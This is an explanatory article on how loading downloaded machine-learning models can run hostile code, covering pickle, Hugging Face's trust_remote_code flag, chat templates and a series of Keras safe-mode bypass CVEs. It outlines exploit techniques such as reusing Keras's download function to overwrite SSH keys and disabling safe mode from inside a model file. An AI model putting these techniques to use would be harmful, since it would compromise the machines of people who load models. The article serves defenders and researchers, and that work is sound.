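# Code execution when loading AI models, beyond pickle

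## What happens when a model is loaded

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a computer adjusted during training. Training a large model costs far more than running it, so developers publish finished models and other people download them. One of the most popular places to do this is the Hub, a site run by the company Hugging Face. It held over 2.1 million models when *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) surveyed it.

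A downloaded *model artifact* is a file or folder containing the trained numbers, some settings and sometimes source code. A library function called the *loader* reads the artifact and rebuilds a usable model in memory. Much of that work is *deserialization*, turning stored bytes or text back into live program objects. At several points, the loader may run instructions that arrived with the download. If a hostile author wrote them, that author can run commands of their choice on the user's machine with the user's privileges, which is called *arbitrary code execution*. The best-known way this happens is through pickle, a storage format built into Python. It can also happen through saved Python functions, configuration files, prompt templates, whole source packages and computation graphs (stored descriptions of a model as operations and the data that flows between them).

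### Why the weights cannot run by themselves

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. *Loading models*, a chapter in the manual for Hugging Face's Transformers library, distinguishes them from the *architecture*, the structure they fill. For instance, BERT is an architecture, and `google-bert/bert-base-uncased` is one set of weights for it.

A weights file is a collection of named arrays. A name such as `model.layers.0.mlp.down_proj.weight` roughly indicates where the array belongs in the model, but the file doesn't contain instructions for computing with it. Those instructions are in the architecture, which is ordinary source code. To build a model of the right shape, the code needs a *configuration*, a short list of settings such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. The new model starts with random weights, and its output is meaningless until the loader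 replaces them with the trained ones.

Language models also need a *tokenizer* to convert text into the integers they work on. In an example from Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025), "Hello world" becomes 9906 and 1917. Another model's tokenizer may number the same words differently.

A model needs code to run. That code can come from a library the user has already installed or be included in the download, and most security problems arise in the second case.

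### One repository, file by file

Hugging Face's *tiny-random/deepseek-v3.1* is a miniature repository in the layout of DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese language model. It has eleven files, and these seven matter here:

| File | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | 1.48 kB | settings for the architecture |
| `configuration_deepseek.py` | 9.9 kB | Python code that interprets the settings |
| `modeling_deepseek.py` | 76.2 kB | Python code for the architecture |
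| `model.safetensors` | 9.93 MB | weights |
| `tokenizer_config.json` | 164 kB | settings for the tokenizer |
| `tokenizer.json` | 9.98 MB | the tokenizer's vocabulary and rules |
| `chat_template.jinja` | 2.93 kB | template for conversations |

A user typically loads such a model with two calls to `from_pretrained()`, one for the model and one for the tokenizer.

The loader reads `config.json` first to determine which class of model to build. When a repository brings its own architecture, an entry called `auto_map` links each kind of request to a Python class in the repository. For example, a `config.json` on Hugging Face for DeepSeek-MoE-16B-chat sets the hidden size to 2048 and maps requests for a text-generating model to the class `DeepseekForCausalLM` in the file `modeling_deepseek`. The hidden size sets the size of some arrays, but the `auto_map` entry selects a program, so a configuration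 file can cause code to run even though it contains only plain text values.

To load that class, Python must import the modeling file, and importing a Python file executes its top-level statements. A malicious statement there will therefore run even if it has nothing to do with the model. Python files that the loader fetches from a repository in this way are called *remote code*. As Hugging Face's *Customizing models* explains, a custom model does not use the library's own modeling code, so the user has to pass `trust_remote_code=True` to load it. This *consent flag* is off by default, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* advises users to turn it on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. In this miniature repository, that code is about 86 kB of Python. Well-known models can need this flag too. On Hugging Face, the standard loading instructions for Kimi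 K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, set it to true.

The loader then builds the model with random weights and replaces them with the trained weights it reads from the file. In this example, the trained weights are stored in safetensors, a format that Hugging Face designed to replace pickle and, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, contributed to the Linux Foundation in March 2026. A safetensors file consists of eight bytes that give the length of a header, the header itself in JSON (a plain-text notation for structured data), and then raw numbers, which leaves little room for malicious code. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that outside auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. The weights are the largest part of what a user thinks of as "the model", but they are about the least likely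 of the example's files to run code.

The tokenizer loads in a similar way. The loader reads `tokenizer_config.json`, identifies the type of model, finds the matching tokenizer class in the library's table and loads the stored vocabulary into it. Normally this uses only installed code. But a repository can include its own tokenizer written in Python, as Kimi K3's does, and then the consent flag applies again.

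The remaining file is the chat template, which specifies how to turn a conversation into the single sequence of tokens that a chat model continues. Markers in the sequence show who is speaking, and they vary even between closely related models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models derived from the same Mistral-7B base: one encloses the user's messages in a pair of instruction tags, while the other labels each speaker's role. The template may be a separate file, as here, or a string inside `tokenizer_config.json`. According to AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*, Amazon's cloud service also accepts a file called `chat_template.json`. Templates are usually written in Jinja, which Hugging Face's *Template writing* describes as allowing "Python-like code", with loops and conditions. Loading only reads the template into memory as text. The library evaluates it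 later, when the user has a conversation to format.

### When code can run, and what an attacker gets

"Loading" in everyday speech covers several moments, and a defence that watches one of them may miss the others.

- **Installing dependencies.** This comes before the loader touches the model. The modeling file in Hugging Face's own tutorial on custom models imports a separate image-model package, timm, which the user must have installed. Installing a Python package can run code from that package, so a model's list of requirements is already a way in.
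- **Loading.** Imported Python files run here, and so do functions that deserialization calls.
- **Formatting a prompt.** The chat template runs here. So does any Python that takes its place: a contributor to the Kimi K3 repository pointed out that the model shipped with no Jinja template at all, and that its prompt format was in a Python file which users could reach only through the consent flag.
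- **Inference.** The model now computes its answers, and the operations in a stored computation graph run. Digregorio and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues, who showed that an attacker can abuse TensorFlow's functions for file and network access at this stage. Repository Python can also take over text generation. A 2026 change to Transformers, recorded in SemanticDiff's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`*, concerns exactly such a file: the library used to run it without asking if the repository was already on the user's disk.

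*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) adds training as another phase, since people often download a model to train it further.

Flaws also differ in what they let an attacker do. Arbitrary code execution is the worst outcome and includes all the others. Some flaws allow less, such as reading files unrelated to the model. The 2026 paper separates legitimate operations from illegitimate ones by target as well as by action. Reading `model.pt` and reading `/etc/passwd`, the Linux list of user accounts, are both file reads, but only the first is a legitimate part of loading a model. Access tokens, private keys and cloud credentials are more valuable targets than the account list. The attacker still needs a way to get the contents out, perhaps over the network or through the model's output if the victim runs it as a public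 service.

An attacker who can write files while a model loads can often use them to run code later, because a computer treats many files as instructions. These include the script that a command shell runs when the user opens a terminal, the table of scheduled jobs, and the source files of every installed Python package. If the attacker can place chosen text in one of these, nothing has to run during loading, because the victim's machine will run the code at the next login or import. What the attacker can achieve depends on which folders the victim's account can change and how much of the file's content the attacker controls.

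### Pickle, and two ways of sorting formats

Pickle converts Python objects to a stream of bytes and back. Many objects can't be rebuilt from stored values alone, so the format lets each one specify how to rebuild it. According to Synopsys, a software company, the object usually supplies a function and its arguments, and pickle calls that function with those arguments when it reads the data. The function is normally a constructor, but an attacker can substitute another, such as one that runs a system command, and pickle will call it too, as designed. Python's documentation, in a copy kept by Chromium, warns users never to unpickle data from an untrusted source. PyTorch, the deep-learning library, long stored weights this way, and it now has a restricted reader, `weights_only=True`, that accepts arrays and simple values and blocks all other imports.

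The obvious remedy is a better format, and Digregorio and colleagues (2025) distinguish formats in two ways. The first is by what the file contains. A *self-contained* format holds everything a single loading call needs to restore the model, while a *weights-only* format holds just the numbers, so the user has to provide the architecture separately. The second is by how the file represents the model. A *code-based* format stores program objects directly, as pickle does, while a *data-based* format describes the model's structure in a notation such as JSON, and the loader builds the model from that description.

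| | Code-based | Data-based |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-contained** | whole models in PyTorch or scikit-learn pickle files | `.keras` archives, TensorFlow's SavedModel, ONNX, Skops |
| **Weights-only** | PyTorch files read with `weights_only=True` | safetensors, TensorFlow checkpoints |

Keras and TensorFlow are closely linked deep-learning libraries, while scikit-learn is a library for more traditional methods. Skops stores scikit-learn models without pickle. ONNX is an exchange format meant to work across all of these libraries.

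The table roughly ranks individual files by safety, with the safest in the lower right corner. The user's risk is less clear because weights-only formats, as the paper puts it, "merely shift the trust problem". The user still has to get the architecture from somewhere, and getting it from a stranger brings the risk with it. For example, the DeepSeek miniature's weights are in the safest corner, but the same folder also contains about 86 kB of Python.

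Loading a data-based format can also execute code. A JSON description cannot execute, but it can contain the name of a function, and a loader that looks up and calls that function lets the file's author choose which code runs. The six previously unknown flaws that the researchers found in Keras and Skops all led to arbitrary code execution, in formats whose security rested on avoiding pickle. Some data-based files also contain code themselves. A `.keras` archive is mostly JSON, but it may include a Lambda layer, which wraps a Python function supplied by the model's author.

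### The threat model

A *threat model* states what an attacker can and cannot do. The 2025 paper's threat model fits nearly all the cases that follow. The attacker can create, alter and distribute model artifacts, either by posting them on a public hub disguised as something legitimate or by sending them directly, such as by email. The attacker has no prior access to the victim's machine and cannot change its settings or the options in the loading call. The victim gets a model from an external source and loads it with the library's usual function. The 2026 paper extends this threat model to inference and training. It assumes that the library is not malicious, although the attacker may misuse its functions. Both papers concern attacks on the host computer, so they do not cover models trained to give harmful or wrong answers.

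Whether code execution counts as a flaw in the loader depends on the options the user sets. The loader is documented to run a repository's Python when `trust_remote_code=True`, so running it is a flaw only when the flag is off.

There is evidence that people post hostile models, though most of it concerns pickle. The 2025 paper cites a count of 91 malicious models found on Hugging Face in three months of monitoring. It also cites Protect AI, a security company that scans the Hub, which had reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. The smaller number is the better guide to actual attacks, since a scanner can flag a file as suspicious for harmless use of a risky feature.

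### What a CVE number records

Published flaws usually have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, made up of a year and a serial number, so that everyone can refer to the same defect. An authorised organisation assigns it; Google did so for several Keras flaws, and GitHub for those in Skops. A typical record, GCVE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), has a title, a publication date (June 3, 2026), an affected version (Transformers 5.2.0) and a short account of how a malicious repository could run code even though the user had set `trust_remote_code=False`.

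Databases often add a severity score from 0 to 10. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2289* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of open-source flaws, gives 7.8 to another Transformers defect, which a crafted `config.json` could trigger in every version before 5.3.0. According to the score's components, the attacker needs no privileges on the machine, but a user has to take some action, which here means loading the model.

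A CVE records that a flaw existed, not that anyone used it against a victim, and researchers reported many of these flaws privately before publishing them. CVE counts are also a poor measure of danger. One Keras report by Digregorio and colleagues received two CVE numbers. Before their work, the `.keras` format and its *safe mode*, the default option meant to refuse Lambda layers containing stored Python code, had no CVEs, and the flaws they then found suggest that few people had looked. Behaviour that maintainers openly document as unsafe may never get a CVE, because they see nothing to fix. TensorFlow's developers, for example, describe SavedModel as insecure for untrusted models. Whether a way around a protection counts as a vulnerability therefore depends partly on whether the maintainers treat that protection as a *security boundary*, meaning one they have promised to uphold.

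## Three views on who should stop code in a model

In 2025, Google's security team and the developers of Keras disagreed over whether a defect needed fixing. Digregorio and colleagues had found that Keras silently ignored safe mode when it loaded a model in its older HDF5 format, so Python code stored in the file ran even when the user had asked for protection. They reported this to Google's Open Source Security Team, which coordinates reports for projects affiliated with Google. The team marked the report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and suggested raising it with Keras directly. The Keras developers then fixed it.

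Developers disagreed about who should stop hostile code. Google's team left that to users, who can isolate a model from the rest of the machine. The Keras developers made the loader refuse the code. Other developers prefer formats that don't store code, or want to move a model's code into a library that users already trust. One organisation can hold several of these views. Hugging Face, for example, asks for consent before running a repository's code and also tries to make such code unnecessary. But the views differ on what counts as a vulnerability, and therefore on who has to act when something goes wrong.

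### Isolation: treat the model as a program

TensorFlow's developers argue for isolation in their security policy, under the heading "TensorFlow models are programs". A TensorFlow model is a computation graph whose operations TensorFlow executes. The developers consider those operations powerful enough that users should assume an untrusted graph can run arbitrary code. They therefore call using an untrusted model "equivalent to running untrusted code" and say that anyone who needs to use one should run it in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what a program can reach, such as files, the network and other processes.

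The warning also covers checkpoints, which hold only the values a model learned and no operations. The user's program may still act on what a checkpoint contains. For example, if the program builds a file path from a stored string, an attacker can change which file it reads or writes by changing that string.

Under the policy, the developers count a flaw as a vulnerability only if it appears in a use they have described as safe. Those uses include reading an untrusted PNG image or CSV table, but not running an untrusted model. Even memory corruption inside an operation counts only if an attacker can exploit it through a benign, production-grade model, and the developers ask people who report such bugs to demonstrate them on one of Alphabet's published models. A company that runs models for several customers has to design the separation between them itself. If it doesn't, the developers don't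 count the resulting security problems as TensorFlow vulnerabilities.

A sandbox's main advantage is that it restricts what code can do, however the code arrived. It can contain a hostile Lambda layer, a hostile configuration file or an attack nobody has thought of yet. TensorFlow's developers also see "no good ways to detect malicious models/graphs/checkpoints" at present, so they don't expect a check before loading to replace a sandbox.

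Google's security team came to a similar conclusion about Keras, telling Digregorio and colleagues that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The team had changed its mind during an earlier report, in which the researchers bypassed safe mode by misusing Keras's own functions. It advised against relying on safe mode for that level of protection and conceded that the name was "maybe a poor" one. It also wrote, about one of the Keras reports, that "a truly safe_mode in Python for this isn't really possible". These remarks carry less weight than a formal policy because they come from private correspondence that the researchers published, and because the team stressed that it did not speak for the Keras developers. Google's position was not entirely consistent either, since as a numbering authority it assigned a CVE to the HDF5 flaw that its security team had declined to treat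 as fixable.

The claim about Python also concerns only loaders that rebuild a whole model, including objects its author defined. Such a loader has to turn a file's JSON into Python objects, and every restriction has to hold throughout that conversion. There are far fewer ways to make a mistake in a loader that only reads arrays of numbers.

Isolation puts the burden on users. They can turn on a safe-mode option with one word in a loading call, but to build a sandbox they have to decide which files, network addresses and hardware the model may use. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed five model-sharing platforms and found none that comprehensively sandboxed custom code during loading. TensorFlow's developers add that graphics processors may leak data between programs that share them, so separating the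 processes may not be enough. A sandbox also can't hide the data the model has to process. Cutting off the network makes that data harder to steal, but hostile code can still read it and tamper with the results.

### Refusal: block code by default

Many users will not build a sandbox because they don't think they need one. Digregorio and colleagues showed four loading scripts to 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 44 worried about arbitrary code execution when Keras safe mode was off, but only 8 did when it was on, and average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10. The sample is small. Google's team could take the result as proof that the name "safe mode" misleads people, while for those who favour refusal, it shows why the option has to work. TechRepublic's *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* makes the same point about organisations, which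 rely on `trust_remote_code=False` to keep untrusted code from running.

The researcher whose report Google's team turned down made this argument well, and OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) reproduces the report. The researcher accepted that Keras's behaviour was in some sense intentional, since the documentation limited safe mode to the newer `.keras` format, but argued that silently ignoring the option "creates a false sense of security". The researcher had asked several colleagues, all security specialists, what they would expect to happen, and none expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation.

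The researcher proposed an error message telling users that safe mode could not protect them. The Keras developers went further and extended safe mode to the old format, including the restrictions they had added after earlier bypasses. This made them responsible for protection that their documentation had not promised.

Hugging Face explicitly promises, through its consent flag, not to run a repository's Python without permission, and maintainers of vulnerability databases assess the loader against that promise. For example, OSV's record of the flaw in Transformers 5.2.0 is labelled "Policy Bypass" because a repository's configuration could override the user's refusal.

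A loader can break the rule even when no hostile code runs. In September 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, described a case in which Transformers saved a repository's Python file to disk before checking for consent. The file did not run if the user declined, but CERT/CC still treated the early write as "violating the security contract" that the library's other loading paths kept. Hugging Face rated the severity as low, but it accepted that this was a defect and fixed the order in version 5.17.0.

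Refusal has a practical advantage over isolation, because one fix protects everyone who upgrades, including people who have never heard of the problem. However, the maintainers may have to keep fixing new bypasses indefinitely. Digregorio and colleagues' first Keras report led the developers to add an *allowlist*, a list of the only modules a model file could name. The researchers got around it with functions from inside Keras, and the developers responded with stricter checks and a *blocklist* of forbidden items. HiddenLayer, a security company, reported another bypass on July 30, 2025, involving the file that holds the weights, according to its *SAI Security Advisory* (2025).

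OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), published in April, describes another flaw in the series. In Keras 3.13.0, a `.keras` file could load a separate TensorFlow SavedModel even with safe mode on. TensorFlow's developers had never promised that an untrusted SavedModel was safe to run, but safe mode seemed to give Keras users that assurance, so a single loading call was subject to two conflicting policies.

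A fix also protects only the people who install it. Keras 3.9.0, released on March 5, 2025, contained important security fixes and was the most downloaded version over the following three weeks. But in the same period, users downloaded two versions from 2023 in large numbers, 2.15.0 about 1.1 million times and 2.13.1 about 900,000 times. Digregorio and colleagues treat these figures as only a hint of how slowly people upgrade, but the figures suggest that a maintainer can fix a vulnerability long before most users are protected from it.

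### Removal: keep code out of the artifact

A restricted file format can keep code out of a model, so the loader doesn't have to block it. scikit-learn's *Model persistence* compares five ways of storing a trained model and labels ONNX the "Most secure option". An ONNX file describes the model as a graph of mostly predefined operations and doesn't include the original Python object. Users can run the model without Python.

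Another way is to build the model's architecture into the library. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74% of the total. They explain that many authors ship their own code because new language models often have components that a configuration file can't describe. For example, if a model represents the positions of words in a new way, its weights are useless without the code that applies it. Once the library includes that code, users can load the weights without having to trust Python code from someone they don't know.

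Users also ask maintainers to move models' code into the official library. Siddiq and colleagues identified these requests as a theme, "Demand for Native Integration", in their study of about 600 developer discussions of consent flags. Users ask partly for security, and partly because some competitive leaderboards forbid remote code and some managed hosting services restrict it, so a model that depends on it may not run there.

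In the Hugging Face discussion *How to use this without trust_code=True?*, ambrosemcduffy wanted to run a model on sensitive in-house data without setting the flag. The reply explained that the model needed the flag only because nobody had yet added its code to Transformers, and reassured the user that the flag does not disclose sensitive data. That is true of the flag itself, but the code it permits could send the data anywhere the user's account can reach. If Transformers had included the model's code, the user would not have had to judge that risk.

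Hugging Face is trying to meet this demand. *Transformers v5* states that the library aims to include all recent architectures and has added one to three models a week for five years. At that rate, the total would be between 260 and 780. The code still exists, and users still have to trust someone, but the library's maintainers can review it once instead of leaving thousands of users to read it separately or skip it.

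Restricting the format reduces flexibility. scikit-learn's developers warn that ONNX doesn't support all of their models, that custom models take extra work, and that users can't recover the original Python object. ONNX therefore suits people who want predictions from a finished model better than people who want to keep developing it. The skops developers acknowledge that their format can't store arbitrary Python, so a model with a custom function won't work. MLflow's *pickle free models* describes a plan to make formats without pickle the default in MLflow, a widely used tool for packaging models. Most users should barely notice the change, but PyTorch users will have to supply an example input, and the new format won't accept one of PyTorch's compiled model types.

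Building architectures into the library shifts the burden to its maintainers. Hugging Face's *Maintain the unmaintainable* describes them as a small team helped by hundreds of volunteers. They pledge to keep supporting all new models "for the foreseeable future", and they already receive complaints about duplicated code and functions with hundreds of arguments.

The work also comes in bursts. Siddiq and colleagues counted 4,898 new Hugging Face repositories with custom code in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen 3. Many were variants of the same few models, so the library did not need thousands of new architectures. But people want to try a new model the day it appears, and until the library supports it, they may only be able to run it by setting a consent flag.

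### What evidence could settle

These views rest partly on values, such as how much inconvenience a user should accept, and partly on factual claims, some of which evidence could settle.

Google's team thinks a Python loader that rebuilds whole models can't reliably filter out hostile code, while the Keras developers keep repairing one. The causes of bypasses are more informative than their number, because all complex software has bugs and few people had examined safe mode before 2025. Forgetting to pass an option to an old loading function is an ordinary mistake, and such mistakes should become rarer as people check the code. If attackers keep finding new ways to make the loader call a dangerous function, the design is probably at fault. Several years of steady outside testing would help to distinguish these possibilities, especially if researchers recorded how much effort each new bypass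 took. The best evidence in favour of filters would be a complete list of what the loader can build, short enough for someone to check every entry.

**Does setting the flag count as consent?** In *Security considerations for trust_remote_code=True*, a discussion about Hugging Face's Diffusers library, one user called the flag "a soft form of consent". People copy it from tutorials, and a software package can set it without telling them. A commenter, speaking personally, questioned why consent would be "soft" when the user has to add the argument, and replied that nobody should put code into production without understanding it.

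Practice often falls short of that standard. In *Risks of Remote Code Execution*, MeanBean-05 asked what the flag might expose them to. Another user explained which files would run and added that the code looked normal "as far as I can tell", which was candid but hardly a security review. Hugging Face also recommends specifying the exact revision of a custom model, so that its author can't change the code after the user has approved it.

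To find out whether consent protects users, researchers would need to measure how many users open the code before setting the flag and how many pin the revision. They could place conspicuous but harmless warning signs in a repository and count how many people decline to run it. They could also survey popular packages to see how often the packages set the flag on the user's behalf. If most users never make a decision, a loader that correctly enforces consent still gives them little protection.

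**Are declarative files and fixed operators harmless?** scikit-learn's developers rank ONNX first for security, yet they recommend running it in a sandbox because its graphs can represent arbitrary computations. They cite "computational and memory exploits", which are different from a graph starting a program or reading a password file. Settling the question for a given format would require checking what every operator can reach outside the graph and testing the software that implements the operators, since a harmless operation can have a dangerous bug. For a configuration file, the test is whether any value can select a function, a module or a download address. The flaws in Keras and Skops refute the general claim that JSON is safe, but they don't show that a more limited format would fail in the same way.

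**Can scanning or isolation make up for a weak loader?** Hugging Face scans every repository for malware and still advises users to "Take extra precaution" with custom models. A fair test of scanners would use hostile and harmless models, include attacks unknown to the scanners' makers, and count both false alarms and misses. Digregorio and colleagues found both kinds of error in a small test on Hugging Face.

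Researchers need to test isolation under ordinary working conditions. They could load a malicious model in the notebooks and containers people use, then check whether it can reach credentials, the network or another customer's data. They would also have to measure how many users load models in a sandbox, because it can't protect those who don't.

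## Can a loader filter out embedded code? Keras Lambda layers and safe mode

Keras builds a neural network from layers, each of which performs one step of the computation. Most layers are classes in the library, so a model file only needs to record each layer's class name and a few settings, such as its number of units. If a developer wants a step that the library doesn't offer, such as a particular way of rescaling an image, they can supply a function through a Lambda layer instead of writing a new class for one line of arithmetic. The name comes from Python's keyword for defining a short unnamed function.

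The Keras developers recommend Lambda layers for simple operations and quick experiments. But people save and share models that contain these layers, and the saved model then has to include each layer's function.

### How Keras stores a function

Keras saves a Lambda layer's function with the model because, unlike an ordinary layer's code, which is already on the recipient's machine, the function may exist only in its author's program. Python compiles functions into *bytecode*, a list of low-level instructions for the interpreter. Keras converts the bytecode to a string of bytes with `marshal`, a module in Python's standard library. It then encodes the bytes as text so they can be stored in `config.json`, the file in a `.keras` archive that describes the model.

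The loader reverses these steps. It decodes the text, uses `marshal` to rebuild the bytecode, and wraps the result in a new function object, along with the original function's default arguments and any outside variables it used. Keras can then call this function like any other. Corgea, a security company, reproduces this code in its analysis of a 2026 flaw.

Several accounts of Keras flaws wrongly describe marshalled code as pickled. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and OSV's *PYSEC-2025-123* (2025) both refer to "pickled code", and Digregorio and colleagues also list pickle as the format of the code in these models. Pickle can call a function while it is still reading a file, whereas marshal only rebuilds the instructions, which run when something calls the function. A victim may never notice the difference. As JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe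 Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025) explains, Keras can execute layers while it reassembles a model, so a hostile function can run before the loading call has finished. The difference matters to anyone designing a defence, because a restricted pickle reader like PyTorch's has no effect on bytecode that never passes through pickle.

Bytecode also isn't always portable, so a Lambda layer may fail to load in an environment that differs from the one where it was saved. For more advanced uses, the Keras developers recommend writing a layer class instead. The model file then holds only the class's settings, and the user has to get its source code separately, possibly from the same stranger who supplied the model.

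A Lambda layer can also refer to a function by name. If the function belongs to an installed module, the file can store just the names of the module and the function, without any code, and the loader uses them to look up the function.

### What safe mode checked at first

Before version 2.13, Keras rebuilt and ran functions stored in a model without requiring the user's consent. CERT/CC published this behaviour as CVE-2024-3660 in *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024). An attacker could take a popular model, add a hostile Lambda layer and redistribute it. Google did not consider this a vulnerability because TensorFlow already warned that models are programs. CERT/CC issued the advisory anyway, to give users a reason to upgrade.

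Keras 2.13 introduced safe mode in 2023, before CERT/CC notified Google of the vulnerability in January 2024, although JFrog presents the option as a response to this CVE. With safe mode on, the loader raises an error if it finds an entry marked as a stored lambda. It doesn't examine the bytecode, since working out what a program does is far harder than detecting that a file contains one. It therefore refuses harmless functions along with hostile ones.

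Safe mode blocks some legitimate models. In *Course 4 Week 4*, a thread on the forum of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, someone reported getting the safe-mode error when they tried to run a course's face-recognition exercise on their own computer. The error message included a warning about arbitrary code execution and instructions to pass `safe_mode=False` if the user trusted the model's source. A student has little reason to distrust course material and could not tell from the message what the function did, so the practical choice was to turn off the protection or skip the exercise.

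The original check was based on the assumption that a model file is dangerous only if it contains code. CERT/CC also pointed out at the time that Keras did not apply the check to models in the older HDF5 and SavedModel formats. Researchers later found ways to exploit both weaknesses.

| CVE | What a hostile file could use | Affected Keras versions | Versions with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-3660 | Python code stored in a Lambda layer | before 2.13 | 2.13 |
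| 2025-1550 | any function Python could import | before 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 2025-8747 | Keras's own download function | 3.0.0 to 3.10.0 | 3.11.0 |
| 2025-9906 | the Keras function that turns safe mode off | 3.0.0 to 3.10.0 | 3.11.0 |
| 2025-9905 | stored code in an HDF5 file | 3.0.0 to 3.11.2 | 3.11.3 |
| 2025-49655 | pickle data inside a PyTorch wrapper layer | 3.11.0 to 3.11.2 | 3.11.3 |
| 2025-12058 | a file path or web address in a text layer | before 3.12.0 | 3.12.0 |
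| 2026-1462 | a separate TensorFlow SavedModel | before 3.13.2, except patched 3.12 releases | 3.12.1 and 3.13.2 |
| 2026-12481 | stored code, when safe mode was neither on nor off | before 3.12.3, and 3.13.0 to 3.14.1 | 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 |
| 2026-12484 | pickle data, under the same condition | before 3.12.3, and 3.13.0 to 3.14.1 | 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 |

### Functions already on the victim's machine

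A `config.json` file gives a module and a class name for each layer. The loader imports the module, looks up the name and builds the object. Digregorio and colleagues found that the loader barely checked what the name referred to. It accepted an ordinary Python function in place of a layer class, even a function for starting other programs. An attacker could also supply the function's arguments through the records Keras keeps of how each layer's output feeds the next layer's input. With this vulnerability, CVE-2025-1550, the attacker's command ran during loading with safe mode on, although the file contained no Python code.

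JFrog described a variant that used a Lambda layer with a named function. It was a little harder to exploit, because Keras always passes a *tensor*, an array of numbers, as the first argument, and the file has to give every other argument by name. Few functions that run system commands can be called that way. But some harmless library functions take another function as an argument and apply it to each item in a list. One in Python's standard library could be called that way, so an attacker could use it to call the dangerous function.

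In version 3.9, the Keras developers replaced this open-ended lookup with an allowlist. The loader checked the first part of the module's name and accepted only four packages, all belonging to the Keras project. This stopped model files from reaching Python's system functions through this lookup, but it relied on Keras's own functions being safe for a model file to call.

Those functions are safe enough when a programmer chooses which one to call and with what arguments, but in a hostile file the attacker chooses both. Misusing trusted, installed functions in this way is called *code reuse*, and JFrog published an example on March 12, 2025, about a week after version 3.9 came out. Keras's `get_file` function downloads a file from a given web address into a given folder. A Lambda layer could name this function, and the model's settings could supply the address and the folder. OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3*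 (2025) records the flaw as CVE-2025-8747 and gives the example of an attacker replacing the list of keys that may log in to the victim's account over SSH, a remote-access system, which would let the attacker log in.

Digregorio and colleagues independently reported the download technique as an optional step in a more serious attack. Keras keeps the safe mode setting in memory while a program runs and has functions for changing it. The allowlist permitted Keras functions, so a model file could call one of them. In the version that INCIBE describes for CVE-2025-9906, one entry in the file turned safe mode off, so the check no longer applied when the loader reached a later entry containing a Lambda layer with stored Python code. The researchers' demonstration changed the same setting through an internal utility and then called Keras's loading function again without protection.

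JFrog's Andrey Polkovnichenko, who reported the download flaw, suggested in the advisory an option to refuse every Lambda layer, a review of the permitted packages for functions that an attacker could misuse, and a user-defined list of allowed functions. The Keras developers took a partly different approach. According to Digregorio and colleagues, they required any object that the loader retrieves from a module to belong to `KerasSaveable`, the family of objects that Keras is designed to save, such as layers. They also blocked several internal utilities by name.

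This rule was better than the one in 3.9. An allowlist of packages admits thousands of functions that nobody wrote with hostile input in mind. The new rule excludes a download utility, for example, because it is not a `KerasSaveable` object. But the rule still depended on Keras being able to safely rebuild any object it was designed to save.

### Old files and approved layers

Before Keras 3.11.3, an attacker didn't need any of these techniques. Keras chose a loader by file extension, and for HDF5 files it called an older function without passing on the safe-mode option. That function rebuilt stored Python code with no restrictions. CERT/CC warned in April 2024 that safe mode did not cover such files, and the flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-9905 about seventeen months later.

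This reduces the practical value of the earlier fixes. The attacker normally chooses the file format, and so could have avoided the hardened `.keras` loader by sending an `.h5` file. The restrictions in 3.9 and 3.11.0 protected users who accepted only `.keras` files, but users who accepted both formats were still exposed to the original, simplest attack. The developers fixed this by passing the option to the old loader.

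The same release fixed a flaw in an approved layer. Keras can run on PyTorch, and its `TorchModuleWrapper` layer lets a Keras model contain a component written for PyTorch. Keras saved that component in `config.json` as PyTorch data encoded as text. HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* (2025) reports that the loader read it back with `weights_only=False`, the PyTorch setting that permits unrestricted pickle. An attacker could therefore put a malicious pickle inside a format designed to avoid pickle. The wrapper came from a permitted package and was a Keras layer, so it satisfied the allowlist and the `KerasSaveable` rule. Safe mode did not block it because it looked for stored lambdas.

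HiddenLayer dates this flaw, CVE-2025-49655, to version 3.11.0, the release that fixed the two code-reuse flaws. Users who upgraded promptly to get those fixes also got the new flaw, though the older versions had worse problems. The episode shows that a filter can weaken when developers add a feature elsewhere in the library. The developers published a fix two weeks after HiddenLayer reported the flaw. HiddenLayer disclosed it publicly on October 17, 2025, after receiving no reply about coordinating the announcement.

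HiddenLayer rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10, higher than any of the related Keras CVEs. Part of the difference comes from how user action is scored. Both this attack and the one using the download flaw begin with someone loading an untrusted file under the default settings. HiddenLayer scored its flaw as needing no action from the victim, while the download flaw was scored 8.8 with loading counted as an action.

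Keras also used to allow pickle data inside NumPy's `.npz` files, an uncommon alternative to HDF5 for storing weights. Digregorio and colleagues found that the developers removed this option in January 2025, nearly a year after someone reported the problem on the bug-bounty platform Huntr, but issued no advisory or CVE. They also found other security-related changes to safe mode that the developers had not publicly announced. The CVE list is therefore an incomplete record of the filter's failures and fixes.

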